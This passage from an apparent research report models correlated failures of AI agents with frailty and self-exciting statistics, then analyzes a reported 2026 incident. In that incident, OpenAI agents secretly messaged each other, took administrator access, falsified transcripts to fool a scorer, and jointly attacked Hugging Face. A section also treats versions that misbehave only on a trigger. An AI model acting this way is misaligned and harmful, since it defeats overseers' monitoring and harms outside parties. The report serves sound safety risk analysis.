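Each mission has its own frailty here, so θ measures how much missions differ in difficulty for this model. Under the fitted gamma distribution, the first agent has less than a 5% chance of failing on about 55% of missions and more than a 95% chance on about 35%. The other 10% or so are in between. With six generators, it would not be surprising if the model nearly always failed some types of task and nearly always passed others. The researchers also used a low sampling temperature of 0.2, which makes a model's output less random, so two copies given the same mission would tend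 to write similar answers.

The same model would have a different θ on a different set of missions. Adding 6,000 missions so easy that both agents always pass would raise θ from 24 to about 63. If every mission were equally hard, θ would be zero.

Both agents ran the same model on every mission in the arm, so the model's general tendency to fail is part of the baseline and has no effect on this θ. The value of 24 therefore can't be compared with the θ of about 1 from the marshmallow data, which measured differences between models.

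An operator should not apply it to copies with different missions either. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked whether an agent's failure on one mission predicted its result on the next, and the largest correlation in any arm was 0.055. Once the operator knows a model's failure rate, a failure on one mission mainly helps predict failures by other copies with the same mission.

### Separating the mission from the model

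Suppose two factors multiply an agent's hazard on a mission: the mission's difficulty for any model, and any extra difficulty it has for that agent's model. Two copies of one model share both factors, but agents running different models share only the first. This extends the previous section's crossed frailties, which had no factor for a particular model on a particular question. If nothing else differs between the arms, the drop in dependence when one agent's model changes reflects the second factor.

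The table gives the log odds ratio for each arm. The odds ratio is the odds that one agent fails when the other fails, divided by the odds that it fails when the other passes. A log odds ratio of zero means the two agents' failures are independent. Some entries are calculated from published differences between arms.

| Arrangement | Same model | Same vendor | Different vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 6.66 | 4.88 | 4.67 |
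| Two-of-three | 4.96 | 3.74 | 3.24 |
| Parallel | 5.04 | 3.40 | 2.92 |

Changing the model lowered the dependence in all six comparisons, each time by more than chance would explain. But even the lowest log odds ratio, 2.92, corresponds to an odds ratio of about 18. In the series runs, joint failures exceeded the rate predicted under independence by 21.6 percentage points when both agents used the same model and by 19.1 points when their models came from different vendors. These two arms had similar failure rates, so their excesses are comparable, and the difference suggests that only about an eighth of the excess was specific to sharing a model.

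In the two-of-three runs, two of the three agents ran Mistral Small in every arm and served as a control. The dependence between them should have stayed the same across arms, and none of 15 comparisons showed a significant change. Drift in tasks or computing conditions is therefore unlikely to have caused the differences between arms.

Changing the model also changes the agent's ability, a second problem that the control does not address. Ministral 8B failed 51% of its series missions, compared with 37% for Mistral Small in the same position. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider this the most serious threat to their interpretation. A cleaner test would pair different models with equal failure rates.

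### What the handoff adds

In the series runs, the first agent's output is part of the second agent's input, so a mistake by the first can cause the second to fail. Bhardwaj and colleagues say this may contribute to the series results but do not measure how much. The control pair from the two-of-three runs allows a rough comparison, because its agents ran the same model but never saw each other's work. Its counts can be reconstructed from the published statistics for 1,281 missions.

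| | Series pair | Pair without contact |
|---|---|---|
| First agent fails | 39% | 39% |
| Second fails when first fails | 92% | 91% |
| Second fails when first passes | 1.4% | 6% |
| θ | 24 | 11 |

Bad input seems to have done little extra damage, since a copy working alone failed 91% of those missions anyway. The difference is larger on missions that the first agent passed, where the second agent seems to have benefited from correct input. θ therefore more than doubles with a handoff, even though the agents are no more alike.

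In another series arm, Mistral Small followed Grok 4.5, a much stronger model, and failed only 5.9% of missions, compared with 37.2% when it followed a copy of itself. Good input evidently prevented many failures. Bad input might do more harm to a second agent that would usually succeed on its own, but the same-model pairs could not test this.

### Failures shared between vendors

Agents from different vendors could fail together because the missions were hard or because the scoring was faulty. If the scoring code rejected correct answers to some missions, every model would fail them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that all four GPT and Claude models it tested were wrong on six of 46 exam questions. It lists flawed questions as a possible cause, along with biases from similar training data.

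Faulty scoring can explain only a small part of these failures. Grok 4.5 failed 1.7% of its 1,901 scored missions, which came from the same generators, so nearly all the missions had an answer that the scoring code would accept. Most of the joint failures were probably on tasks that are hard for mid-sized models.

Other studies also find that models from different companies make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) analyzed 2,485 pairs of models. When both models were wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, and being from the same company raised that rate by only two percentage points. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so dependence may not disappear as models improve.

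In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. On a multiple-choice test, models can agree because one wrong option is attractive, so these figures are only indirect evidence about agents' actions.

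*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for such questions. For each pair of models, it uses the remaining models to estimate how often wrong answers to a question would coincide anyway. Agreement beyond that estimate is better evidence of a weakness specific to the pair. An agent developer could similarly run several other models on each mission and check whether two copies fail together more often than the mission's difficulty predicts.

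It is unclear whether the vendor matters once the models differ. In the series runs, the log odds ratio was slightly higher for the same vendor than for a different one, but the difference could be due to chance. θ was lower for the same vendor (7.8) than for a different one (9.8), and so was the share of failures that the two agents had in common. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the lower share to Ministral's higher failure rate, which led to many missions that only Ministral failed. In these arms, they tested only one alternative model from the same vendor and one from a different vendor, which is too few to draw conclusions about vendors in general.

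### What pass/fail results leave out

Bonetti, Ratti and Hofvind (2026), in *A general class of shared gamma frailty models for risk prediction*, developed a frailty model for pass/fail outcomes and applied it to women's attendance at breast cancer screening in Oslo. In their model, a member with frailty Z has a success probability of

B^Z

where B is the probability at a frailty of 1. Writing B as exp(−H) gives exp(−ZH), the usual chance of survival, evaluated once at the end. The formulas for one and two members therefore carry over. (Their θ is the inverse of the frailty variance, so a large value in their paper means a small θ here.)

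The model reduces everything that happens during a mission to one number, H. Like METR's records, it omits the time of failure, so an analyst cannot tell whether the second agent failed soon after receiving a bad handoff or much later.

Pass/fail data from pairs also can't test the choice of frailty distribution. The series table has three independent proportions, and the model has three unknowns, θ and an H for each agent, so it can match any table with positive dependence. A positive stable frailty reproduces the same four counts exactly. Under the gamma distribution, one agent's failure multiplies the other's hazard by 25 throughout the mission. Under the positive stable, the multiplier is over 200 when one pair in 20 has had a failure, and it falls to about 22 by the end. An operator deciding how quickly to stop the other copies would need failure times to know which distribution is right.

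Running more than two copies on each mission gives a partial check of the gamma model. In one arm, four copies of Mistral Small each worked separately on the same 717 missions, and all four passed on 53.3% of them. The gamma model fitted to the pair without contact predicts 53.7%, and a model that treats the copies as independent predicts 13.5%, assuming that each copy's pass rate was the same in both arms.

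The frailty model does well here, but a simpler model does equally well. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) assumes that all copies share one outcome with probability ρ and are otherwise independent. With ρ set to 0.85, the correlation for the pair without contact, this model predicts 53.6%.

Extrapolating from pairs to larger groups can also give badly wrong estimates. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed two sets of probabilities for three components. Both sets had the same individual and pairwise pass rates, but all three components passed together 39% of the time in one and 33% in the other. They then drew data from the second set and fitted a model that predicted 39%. The model's lower confidence bound should have been at or below the true value in 95% of simulations, but it was in only 36% with 250 missions and 1% with 2,000, because more data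 moved the bound closer to the wrong estimate.

### What a second copy adds

If an operator runs two copies of Mistral Small separately and needs only one to pass, the second copy lowers the failure rate from 39% to 36%, based on the rates for the pair without contact. If the copies failed independently, the rate would fall to 16%.

Under the gamma model, a majority vote among three copies would fail on 39% of missions, the same as a single copy. If the copies failed independently, the vote would fail on about 34%. Bhardwaj and colleagues get about 37% under a different assumption about how three copies fail together. With a correlation of 0.85, even an unlimited number of copies on one mission would provide only as much information about the average pass rate as 1.2 independent attempts.

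Using a different model helps more. In the two-of-three runs, two copies of the same model both failed on 83% of the missions where either did. When one copy was replaced with a different model, this fell to 62% if the new model came from the same vendor and 64% if it came from another. An operator who wants a second opinion is therefore better off using a different model, but can still expect the two agents to fail together on many missions.

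These percentages come from agents that failed about two missions in five, and unauthorized actions are normally much rarer. When Grok 4.5 came first and failures were uncommon, both agents failed on only 29% of the missions where either did, although the log odds ratio was 7.3, the highest in the study. This share depends heavily on how often each agent fails, so the 83% figure should not be applied to rare incidents.

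## A thousand instances of one model

The paired agents failed about two missions in five. Unauthorized actions should be much rarer, but a company may run enough copies for incidents to occur even when the hazard is tiny. Suppose it runs 1,000 instances of a new model version, each on its own assignment, with an average hazard of 0.0001 per instance-day. A single instance would run for about 27 years before its first incident, but the fleet would have one about every ten days.

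The 0.0001 is an average over all the versions the company might have ended up with. This version has its own unknown frailty, Z, which multiplies the hazard of all 1,000 instances. One version is not enough to estimate θ, as in the hard drive example, so the calculations use several values. The fleet and all figures calculated from it are hypothetical.

### Waiting for the first incident

Let n be the number of instances and H the cumulative hazard of one instance whose frailty is 1. The joint survival formula for two group members extends directly to n:

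P(no incident) = (1 + θnH)^(−1/θ)

In this fleet nH grows by 0.1 a day.

| Days | nH | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.09 | 0.40 |

θ hardly affects the chance of an incident on the first day. By day 100, a fleet without a shared frailty has almost certainly had an incident, while a fleet with θ = 4 has a 40% chance of having had none. When θ is this large, 44% of versions have less than a tenth of the average hazard, so long periods without an incident are common.

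The median wait for the first incident is 7 days when θ is 0, 10 days when θ is 1 and 37 days when θ is 4. The mean wait is 10/(1 − θ) days when θ is below 1, and infinite otherwise. A company that plans around the mean could therefore be badly misled.

n and H enter the formula only as a product, so doubling the fleet has the same effect as doubling the time. Without a shared frailty, doubling either one squares the chance of having no incidents. With θ at 4, a fleet sixteen times as large would still have a 20% chance of going 100 days without an incident, half the original fleet's chance.

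### Ten incidents on average

Over 100 days the fleet should have about ten incidents on average, whatever the value of θ, but the number varies much more when the instances share a frailty.

If Z were known, each instance would have an incident with probability 1 − exp(−ZH), independently of the others. When that probability is small, the total closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare independent events, with mean ZnH. Averaging over a gamma-distributed Z then gives a negative binomial distribution. With m = nH, its variance is

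m + θm²

The first term is the chance variation that remains when Z is known. The second comes from not knowing Z and grows with the square of the expected count. Statisticians call counts *overdispersed* when their variance is larger than that of a Poisson distribution with the same mean.

| Incidents in 100 days | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Variance | 10 | 110 | 410 |
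| Chance of none | 0.005% | 9% | 40% |
| Chance of 5 to 15 | 92% | 40% | 18% |
| Chance of 30 or more | 1 in 4 million | 6% | 10% |

When θ is 1, the negative binomial takes a simple form in which the chance of exactly k incidents is

P(N = k) = (1/(1 + m)) · (m/(1 + m))^k

The chance of 30 or more incidents is then (10/11)^30, or 5.7%. An exact calculation, in which each instance can have only one first incident, gives 5.5%, with an average of 9.9 incidents and a variance of 106. The approximation is good because even a version with three times the average hazard would have incidents in only 3% of its instances. The approximation would fail for a version in which most instances misbehaved.

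With θ at 1, 30 incidents could easily come from a version that was worse than average from the start. An analyst who assumed independence would instead treat them as proof that something had gone wrong during the run, such as an attack or a faulty update.

### After an incident or a clean month

The posterior-mean formula used for the hard drives gives the estimated multiplier after any record. The table shows the results for three possible records of this fleet.

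| Record | θ = 0.2 | θ = 1 | θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident on day 1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 30 days without an incident | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| First incident on day 30 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The version looks worse than average if its first incident comes before day 10, and better than average if it comes later. This holds for every positive θ, because an average version would have had one incident by day 10. When θ is 1, even a late incident doubles the estimate.

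The updated gamma distribution also gives the uncertainty around these estimates. If θ is 1 and an incident occurs on day 1, the version still has a 30% chance of being better than average. The chance of an incident in the following week is 63%, compared with 39% if day 1 had none.

Each of the other 999 instances has about a 0.5% chance of an incident in the next 30 days, so none of them looks alarming on its own. Together they have an expected 5.5 incidents, compared with 2.7 if there had been no incidents on day 1. Stopping the instance that misbehaved does not reduce that expected total, and reviewing 50 of the other instances would cover only a twentieth of them.

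Suppose a review removes an instance's risk for 30 days. After a clean first day, the company would need about 366 reviews to prevent one incident. After an incident on day 1, it would need 183, so reviewing every instance is then worthwhile if an incident costs more than 183 reviews. The full review may cost much less if the problem has a shared cause, such as a badly worded instruction or a permission that every instance has, because checking it once covers the whole fleet.

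With θ at 0.2, the incident raises the estimate by only a fifth and is a much weaker reason for a full review. If the transcript shows a cause specific to that assignment, such as a password left in one customer's files, the formula overstates the risk that the other instances will misbehave.

### What a clean pilot shows

Suppose the company runs its 1,000 instances as a 30-day pilot and has no incidents in those 30,000 instance-days. All of that time counts as evidence about this version on these assignments, and the estimated multiplier falls to 0.25 if θ is 1.

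The pilot is weaker evidence about versions in general, which the company needs to know about when it plans its next version. The company might be unsure whether the average hazard is 0.0001 or 0.00001. If instances were independent, a clean pilot would have a 5% chance under the higher figure and a 74% chance under the lower one, so it would multiply the odds in favor of the lower figure by 15. With θ at 1, the chances are 25% and 77% and the factor falls to 3. With θ at 4, it falls to 1.6.

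Extending the pilot does not solve the problem, because a perfect record may only mean that this version is unusually safe. With θ at 1, a clean record from one version cannot shift these odds by more than a factor of 10, however long the pilot runs, and with θ at 4 the limit is 1.8.

This affects the forecast for the next version. If the company began with even odds between the two hazards and θ is 1, it should expect 3.2 incidents when it runs 1,000 instances of the next version for 100 days. It would expect only 1.6 if it treated the pilot's instances as independent.

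### Four models instead of one

The company could instead run 250 instances of each of four models. Suppose all four have the same average hazard and independent frailties, with θ = 1. Each model has a 1/(1 + 2.5) chance of getting through 100 days without an incident, and the fleet's chance is that number to the fourth power. In general, splitting the fleet equally among k models reduces the variance of its incident count to m + θm²/k.

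| Models | Chance of no incident in 100 days | Variance | Chance of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 110 | 6% |
| 2 | 3% | 60 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 35 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20 | 0.05% |

Using four models instead of one leaves the average at ten incidents but makes both a disaster and a clean record less likely, so the better choice depends on how harm grows with the number of incidents. If staff can handle ten incidents but not thirty, four models are better. If a single incident would do most of the damage, for example by making a trade secret public, the company may prefer one model and its 9% chance of having no incidents. If harm is proportional to the number of incidents, the expected harm is the same either way.

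Using several models also makes it easier to respond when something goes wrong. After an incident on day 1, the estimate for the affected model rises to nearly 2 while the estimates for the other three barely change, so the company can stop a quarter of its fleet and keep the rest running. The company also learns more from a clean pilot. Thirty days without an incident across four models would shift the odds between the two average hazards by a factor of 7, compared with 3 for one model.

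But the other models have to be about as safe as the first. If the other three had twice its average hazard, the fleet would have 17.5 incidents on average with a variance of 99, so the company would have many more incidents and only slightly less spread.

The frailties may not be independent, since models from different developers may learn from similar data and often receive the same instructions and tools. If every pair of frailties had a correlation of 0.6, the variance with four models would be 80 rather than 35, and adding more models could not bring it below 70. The chance of a clean record would then be about 3% rather than 0.7%, if each frailty were the sum of a gamma-distributed part common to all four models and a part specific to its own model.

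In the experiments with paired agents, switching to a different vendor's model removed only about an eighth of the excess joint failures. Those agents shared a mission, so the result is weak evidence about the correlation in a fleet with separate assignments. But it is a reason to be cautious about the figures for four models.

### Other distributions for the frailty

All these results assume a gamma distribution, and there is no obvious reason to expect one among AI versions.

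For any frailty distribution, the chance of no incident is the average of exp(−ZnH). Balan and Putter call this the distribution's Laplace transform and show that its derivatives also give the average frailty among units that have not had an event. The table compares four distributions with mean 1. One is the inverse Gaussian, which *Determinant factors of leprosy-related disability* describes as an alternative to the gamma with similarly simple formulas. Another is a two-point distribution in which 1% of versions have a multiplier of 100 and the rest never misbehave.

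| Frailty distribution | Variance | No incident in 100 days | Multiplier after an incident on day 1 | Multiplier after 30 clean days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 1 | 9% | 1.8 | 0.25 |
| Inverse Gaussian | 1 | 3% | 1.7 | 0.38 |
| Gamma | 99 | 93% | 9.2 | 0.003 |
| Two-point | 99 | 99% | 100 | Practically 0 |

The first two rows imply fairly similar responses to an early incident. They differ more for quiet periods because the gamma distribution puts more probability on very safe versions. About one version in ten has less than a tenth of the average hazard under the gamma, compared with one in 250 under the inverse Gaussian.

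The last two rows have the same mean and variance, but they imply very different incident rates after an incident on day 1. Under the two-point distribution, that incident proves that the version is one of the dangerous ones, so the rest of the fleet should have about ten incidents a day. Under the gamma distribution, it should have about one. A day without incidents is almost as conclusive under the two-point distribution that the version is not dangerous, because a dangerous version would have had about ten that day.

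The two-point distribution is unrealistically extreme. If a version had its first incident on day 30, the distribution would imply a multiplier of 100 even though the fleet had just gone 29 days without one, and a sensible analyst would discard the distribution. Medical statisticians use a milder version for diseases in which some patients never have the event. *A Weibull mixture cure frailty model for high-dimensional covariates* combines a group of such patients with a gamma frailty. If half of all AI versions never misbehaved, and the other half had gamma frailties with a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, the multiplier would be 3.3 after an incident on day 1 and 0.04 after 30 clean days.

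The fleet's own record is little help in choosing among these distributions. *Analysis of recurrent events in cluster randomised trials* points out that nobody observes the frailties, so it is hard to judge how well a distribution fits. It recommends using the gamma and repeating the analysis with a log-normal as a check. That is reasonable for a trial with many patients, but here it would compare two smooth distributions and leave out the possibility that a few versions are far worse than the rest. *Fitting Phase-Type Frailty Models* (Yslas, 2021) offers a family that can approximate any frailty distribution, but fitting it would take data from many versions.

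### Harmless until a trigger appears

In every model so far, a clean record is evidence that a version is safe, because a dangerous one would probably have misbehaved already. This reasoning may not hold if the version is harmless until something in its surroundings changes, such as the date, the software or its permissions.

Suppose such a trigger has a 0.01% chance of appearing each day, and every instance misbehaves as soon as it appears. The average hazard is again 0.0001 per instance-day, and the expected number of incidents in 100 days is again about ten. But there is a 99% chance of no incidents and a 1% chance that all 1,000 instances misbehave.

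The two-point distribution also gives a 99% chance of a clean 100 days. Under that distribution, a clean month shows that the version is safe, whereas with a trigger, the risk after a clean month is the same as on the first day. If the company were unsure how often triggers appear and gave that rate a gamma distribution with a variance of 1, thirty clean days would lower its estimate by only 0.3%. Running 1,000 copies doesn't add any information, because they all ran during the same 30 days and the same trigger would affect all of them.

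A company that considers both explanations possible may learn little about the hazard from good behavior. Suppose it initially gives equal probability to a gamma frailty with θ = 1 and to the trigger. Thirty clean days have a 25% chance under the gamma and a 99.7% chance under the trigger, so the trigger's probability rises from 50% to 80%. The estimated hazard falls by only 15%, compared with 75% under the gamma alone. By day 100 it has risen back to 92% of its original value, because more clean days make the trigger even more likely.

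The company could learn more by varying the conditions than by adding copies. It could move the date forward in some test environments, change the tools in others, and give some instances the permissions it plans to grant later. Adding copies does increase exposure to the trigger if the instances have different assignments and each might encounter it separately, for example in a rare type of document.

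### Losses that a larger fleet does not dilute

Investors face a similar problem when many of their loans depend on the same economy. In a preliminary paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) apply this idea to fleets of AI agents. They cite research which found that corporate defaults cluster more than measured economic factors can explain, so the models needed an unobserved frailty. In their view, the partly unobservable state of a shared AI model plays the same role for agents.

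In their basic model, an agent's loss is the sum of its own random loss, with mean μ, and a common shock of size M that hits every agent with probability p. They measure risk by *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. As the fleet grows, the agents' own losses average out, but the shock does not. If the worst cases make up a share s of the total, and p is no larger than s, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

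Mp/s + μ

Adding agents cannot lower this limit, which is 0.75 for the illustrative values M = 1, p = 0.03, s = 0.05 and μ = 0.15, compared with an average loss of 0.18.

The frailty model has a similar limit. The share of instances that have an incident has a variance of about H/n + θH², and only the first term shrinks as the fleet grows. In the worst 5% of cases, the hypothetical fleet would average 41 incidents with one model and θ = 1, 25 with four independent models, and 17 with fully independent instances.

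Nagaraj and Lee also simulate agents that handle customer accounts and calculate the buffer each would need to cover a 99th-percentile loss. A single agent needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256, the figure falls to $153 per agent if the agents are independent, but only to $782 if they share a model. Nagaraj and Lee say that agents sharing a model get essentially no benefit from pooling, but $782 is about a third of what a single agent needs.

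Their common shock resembles the trigger more than a shared frailty. It occurs with a fixed probability, so a clean record gives no reason to lower the estimate. This matters for their main policy conclusion, that monitoring and later detection cannot reduce the risk of irreversible harm from a shared model. They assume that these controls act only after such harm is done, which is fair if every instance misbehaves at once.

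If incidents arrive over days or weeks, a company that detects the first one can prevent most of the rest, even when each is irreversible. In the hypothetical fleet with θ at 1, stopping every instance after the first incident would reduce the average number of incidents in 100 days from 10 to 0.9. The company would lose work, however, because the fleet would run for an average of only 24 days. A less drastic rule would stop the fleet when the estimated multiplier rises above 2, which would take two incidents before day 5, three before day 10 or four before day 15.

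The measures Nagaraj and Lee recommend would help under either assumption. They suggest removing agents' ability to take the most destructive actions. They also treat a staged rollout, which gives a new version to only part of the fleet at first, as a way to limit how many agents a bad update can affect. In their example with irreversible harm, the risk measure is 0.304 for a fully exposed fleet, and their formula gives 0.157 if only half the agents are exposed. A staged rollout gives the same protection against a high frailty if the first stage lasts long enough for incidents to appear. It helps against the trigger only if the trigger appears before the rollout is complete.

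They also find that using different models may not be enough. In one of their examples, no two agents share a model, but agents copy their peers more when conditions are bad, so their losses rise together. Expected shortfall is 0.29, compared with an average loss of 0.17. Splitting the fleet into 16 groups that do not interact and face independent conditions reduces the gap between the two from 0.12 to 0.02. The result depends on agents deferring to one another more under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture. They cite an experiment in which language models followed the crowd less often than human professionals did, but it did not test behavior under stress.

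None of the paper's numbers come from real deployments. Nagaraj and Lee say that the most important quantities are also the hardest to estimate, because an organization may have seen at most one fleet-wide event in its history. They add that total losses are not enough to tell whether agents failed together because of a hidden common factor or because one failure set off others. To distinguish these causes, they suggest deliberately varying which agents can communicate.

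## The Hugging Face incident

The calculations for the hypothetical fleet assumed that its instances never influence one another. In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation at OpenAI found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A weakness in their shared model, the tasks they were working on, or the messages they exchanged could have caused so many agents to misbehave together.

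Two reports on the attack appeared on 26 August, one of them by OpenAI. The other was *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who examined about 1,300 transcripts and the messages between agents. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

### Timeline of the incident

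The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Some tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May and June | Agents in training leave one another messages on an internal service, without authorization |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to that service |
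| 5–6 July | OpenAI investigates an outage and rebuilds the service, which erases the messages |
| 7 July | ExploitGym runs resume, with tens of thousands of agents |
| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards |
| 10 July | An agent finds exposed Hugging Face credentials and posts them |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, and most of those on the main board join in |
| 12 July | Many agents stop running at the same moment |
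| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining agents |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and discloses it |

About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

Of the 1,200 agents on the board, 700 (58%) joined the attack, but that share understates how readily they joined. Among the 533 active agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% joined. That group supplied at least 480 of the 700, which leaves at most about 220 among the other 670 or so. Some of those others had probably stopped before the attack or arrived as it was winding down. A survival analysis would treat an agent that stopped early as censored,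 not as one that declined.

Few agents are known to have declined all or part of the activity. One judged it malicious and stayed out. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. The same agent had also found the Hugging Face credentials and developed the first successful break-in, so whether it counts as prone to misbehavior depends on which action the analyst is timing.

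### What the investigators could not see

OpenAI chose the dates of the outside investigation, agreed on its questions, and could redact non-public information. The investigators spent six days at the company and could not run the main model themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although it was one of the two models in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing.

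The records also include at least 96 transcripts with outputs that agents falsified, apparently while testing ways to fool an automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler falsification.

The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent saw the current time. In their checks, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. Those checks overrepresented stretches with many known times, and some estimates near the start or end of a transcript may be off by hours. Such errors could put an agent's first message and its first violation in the wrong order.

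OpenAI chose most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, so the investigators had almost no record of the tens of thousands that had not. This is the most serious limit on using the transcripts for a survival analysis.

### A disposition shared through the model

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, a model that persists for a long time, and messages between agents. Each factor corresponds to a different statistical model. Persistence is a trait of the AI model, so a shared frailty could represent it.

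The strongest evidence for this account comes from training. OpenAI trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration between agents. In some training tasks, agents earned a reward after cheating or tampering with their environment, which reinforced the behavior. OpenAI's review found that agents probed forbidden infrastructure more often as one of the training runs behind the model progressed. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant in that run, but the rate of more serious cases rose sharply.

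Agents also arrived at the same behavior independently. After OpenAI erased the old messages, agents found a new way to communicate. The agent that started the main board did not know that others had started a different one about five hours earlier. At least three agents falsified their own transcripts before another agent's method became widely known. A common disposition would explain these parallel discoveries better than contagion.

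The two models may also differ in disposition. A search for agents that had used the board returned 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If the 95% and 5% shares apply to the 700 participants, about 62% of the research model's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with 29% of Sol's. This report calculated these percentages from rounded figures. Differences in the models' tasks or arrival times could also explain the gap. OpenAI did not publish how many agents of each model it launched.

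Even a shared disposition can depend on more than the weights. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A frailty estimated from this evaluation could therefore be far too high for the same weights in ordinary use.

### Impossible tasks and an imagined scorer

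According to OpenAI, ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. By these figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

This is strong evidence that the tasks mattered, although agents might discuss a hard task more often even if it did not make them more likely to misbehave. "Unsolved" may also be an imperfect measure of "impossible". The benchmark's creators estimated that 30–40% of the targets were impossible, which is more than the share that nobody had solved. Either their estimate is too high or some recorded solutions came from cheating.

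The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they also shared a belief that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI used no such check. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it. The investigators did not check these classifications carefully.

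On this account, OpenAI created a common shock by launching thousands of agents with impossible tasks and the same apparent obstacle. The agents could all have turned to cheating even if the model had no unusual weakness and they did not influence one another.

The timing is harder to explain this way. The tasks had been impossible since the launch, but participation in the attack rose from about 20% of agents on the board to over 90% on 11 July, after one agent demonstrated a way into Hugging Face's systems. If the same agents had been present throughout, a rise from 20% to 90% would take a cumulative hazard of ln(0.8/0.1), or 2.1, compared with 0.22 for the first 20%. The agents would therefore have accumulated about nine times as much hazard in part of one day as in all the time before it, and a constant frailty cannot explain such a jump either.

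### Agents that informed and recruited one another

The agents' messages explain the timing. One agent found the credentials and posted them, and the next day it developed a way to extract data from Hugging Face. Another agent reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds then left other projects to join. Most of them probably could not have joined without these posts.

Some agents also assigned work to others. While it was active, one coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents sampled at random, nine had received assignments that came from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. Agents also persuaded others to risk failing their own tasks in experiments that might help the group.

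The spread of falsified transcripts shows how an independent discovery can turn into contagion. The first successful falsifications had little effect on other agents. On 9 July, one agent published a working method, others copied it, and at least 30 had falsified some of their outputs by the end of the day.

Direct recruitment may have mattered less than information. Among the 100 agents whose reasons the investigators classified, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labor, and 21 mentioned helping the group. (An agent could have several reasons.) Most had their own motive for wanting access, and the board gave them the opportunity.

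Contagion can also outlast the agents that start it. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's service. An analyst who looked only for messages between agents running at the same time would have missed this connection.

But contagion does not explain all of the board's growth. OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, which would have raised the number of users even without recruitment. Many of the agents that found the board were also already looking for a way to cheat, so they might have misbehaved without it.

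The evidence favors a combination of causes. The tasks gave many agents a reason to cheat, training probably made them more likely to do so, and messages between agents turned scattered cheating into a joint attack. The reports lack the data to measure how much each cause contributed.

### A hazard with three sources

The following model includes all three. For instance i at time t, the hazard is

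hᵢ(t) = Z · Cᵢ(t) · h0(t) + Σ aᵢⱼ · exp(−b(t − tⱼ))

Z is the model version's frailty. Cᵢ(t) represents conditions that instances share and is normally 1. It might be 20 for every instance with an impossible task, or rise for the whole fleet when a password leaks.

The sum runs over every other instance j that had its incident at an earlier time tⱼ. Each of these incidents raises the hazard of instance i by aᵢⱼ, and the increase fades at rate b. If i cannot learn about or use what j did, aᵢⱼ is zero. Statisticians call this a *self-exciting* process, because events raise the rate of further events. Alan Hawkes introduced the standard version in 1971.

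Suppose a fleet has 1,000 instances, each incident adds 0.0001 a day to the hazard of every other instance, and b is 0.2 a day. Over time, each incident adds 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, to every other instance's cumulative hazard, causing about 0.5 further incidents. Those cause about 0.25 more, and so on, so each incident that arises on its own leads to about two in total, including itself. If each incident added 0.0003 a day instead, it would cause about 1.5 others, and incidents would multiply until few instances had not yet misbehaved.

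The additive form assumes that a model's disposition does not affect how it responds to other agents. That is doubtful here because OpenAI trained the research model to collaborate. If such training makes agents more willing to follow one another, the sum should have its own multiplier, shared by all instances of the version. Two versions might then behave equally well in isolation but very differently once they can communicate.

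The terms aᵢⱼ could also be negative, because a message can lower the hazard. For example, one agent dropped the plan to email a dataset's owner when the other agent vetoed it.

### Why a frailty fit cannot detect messages

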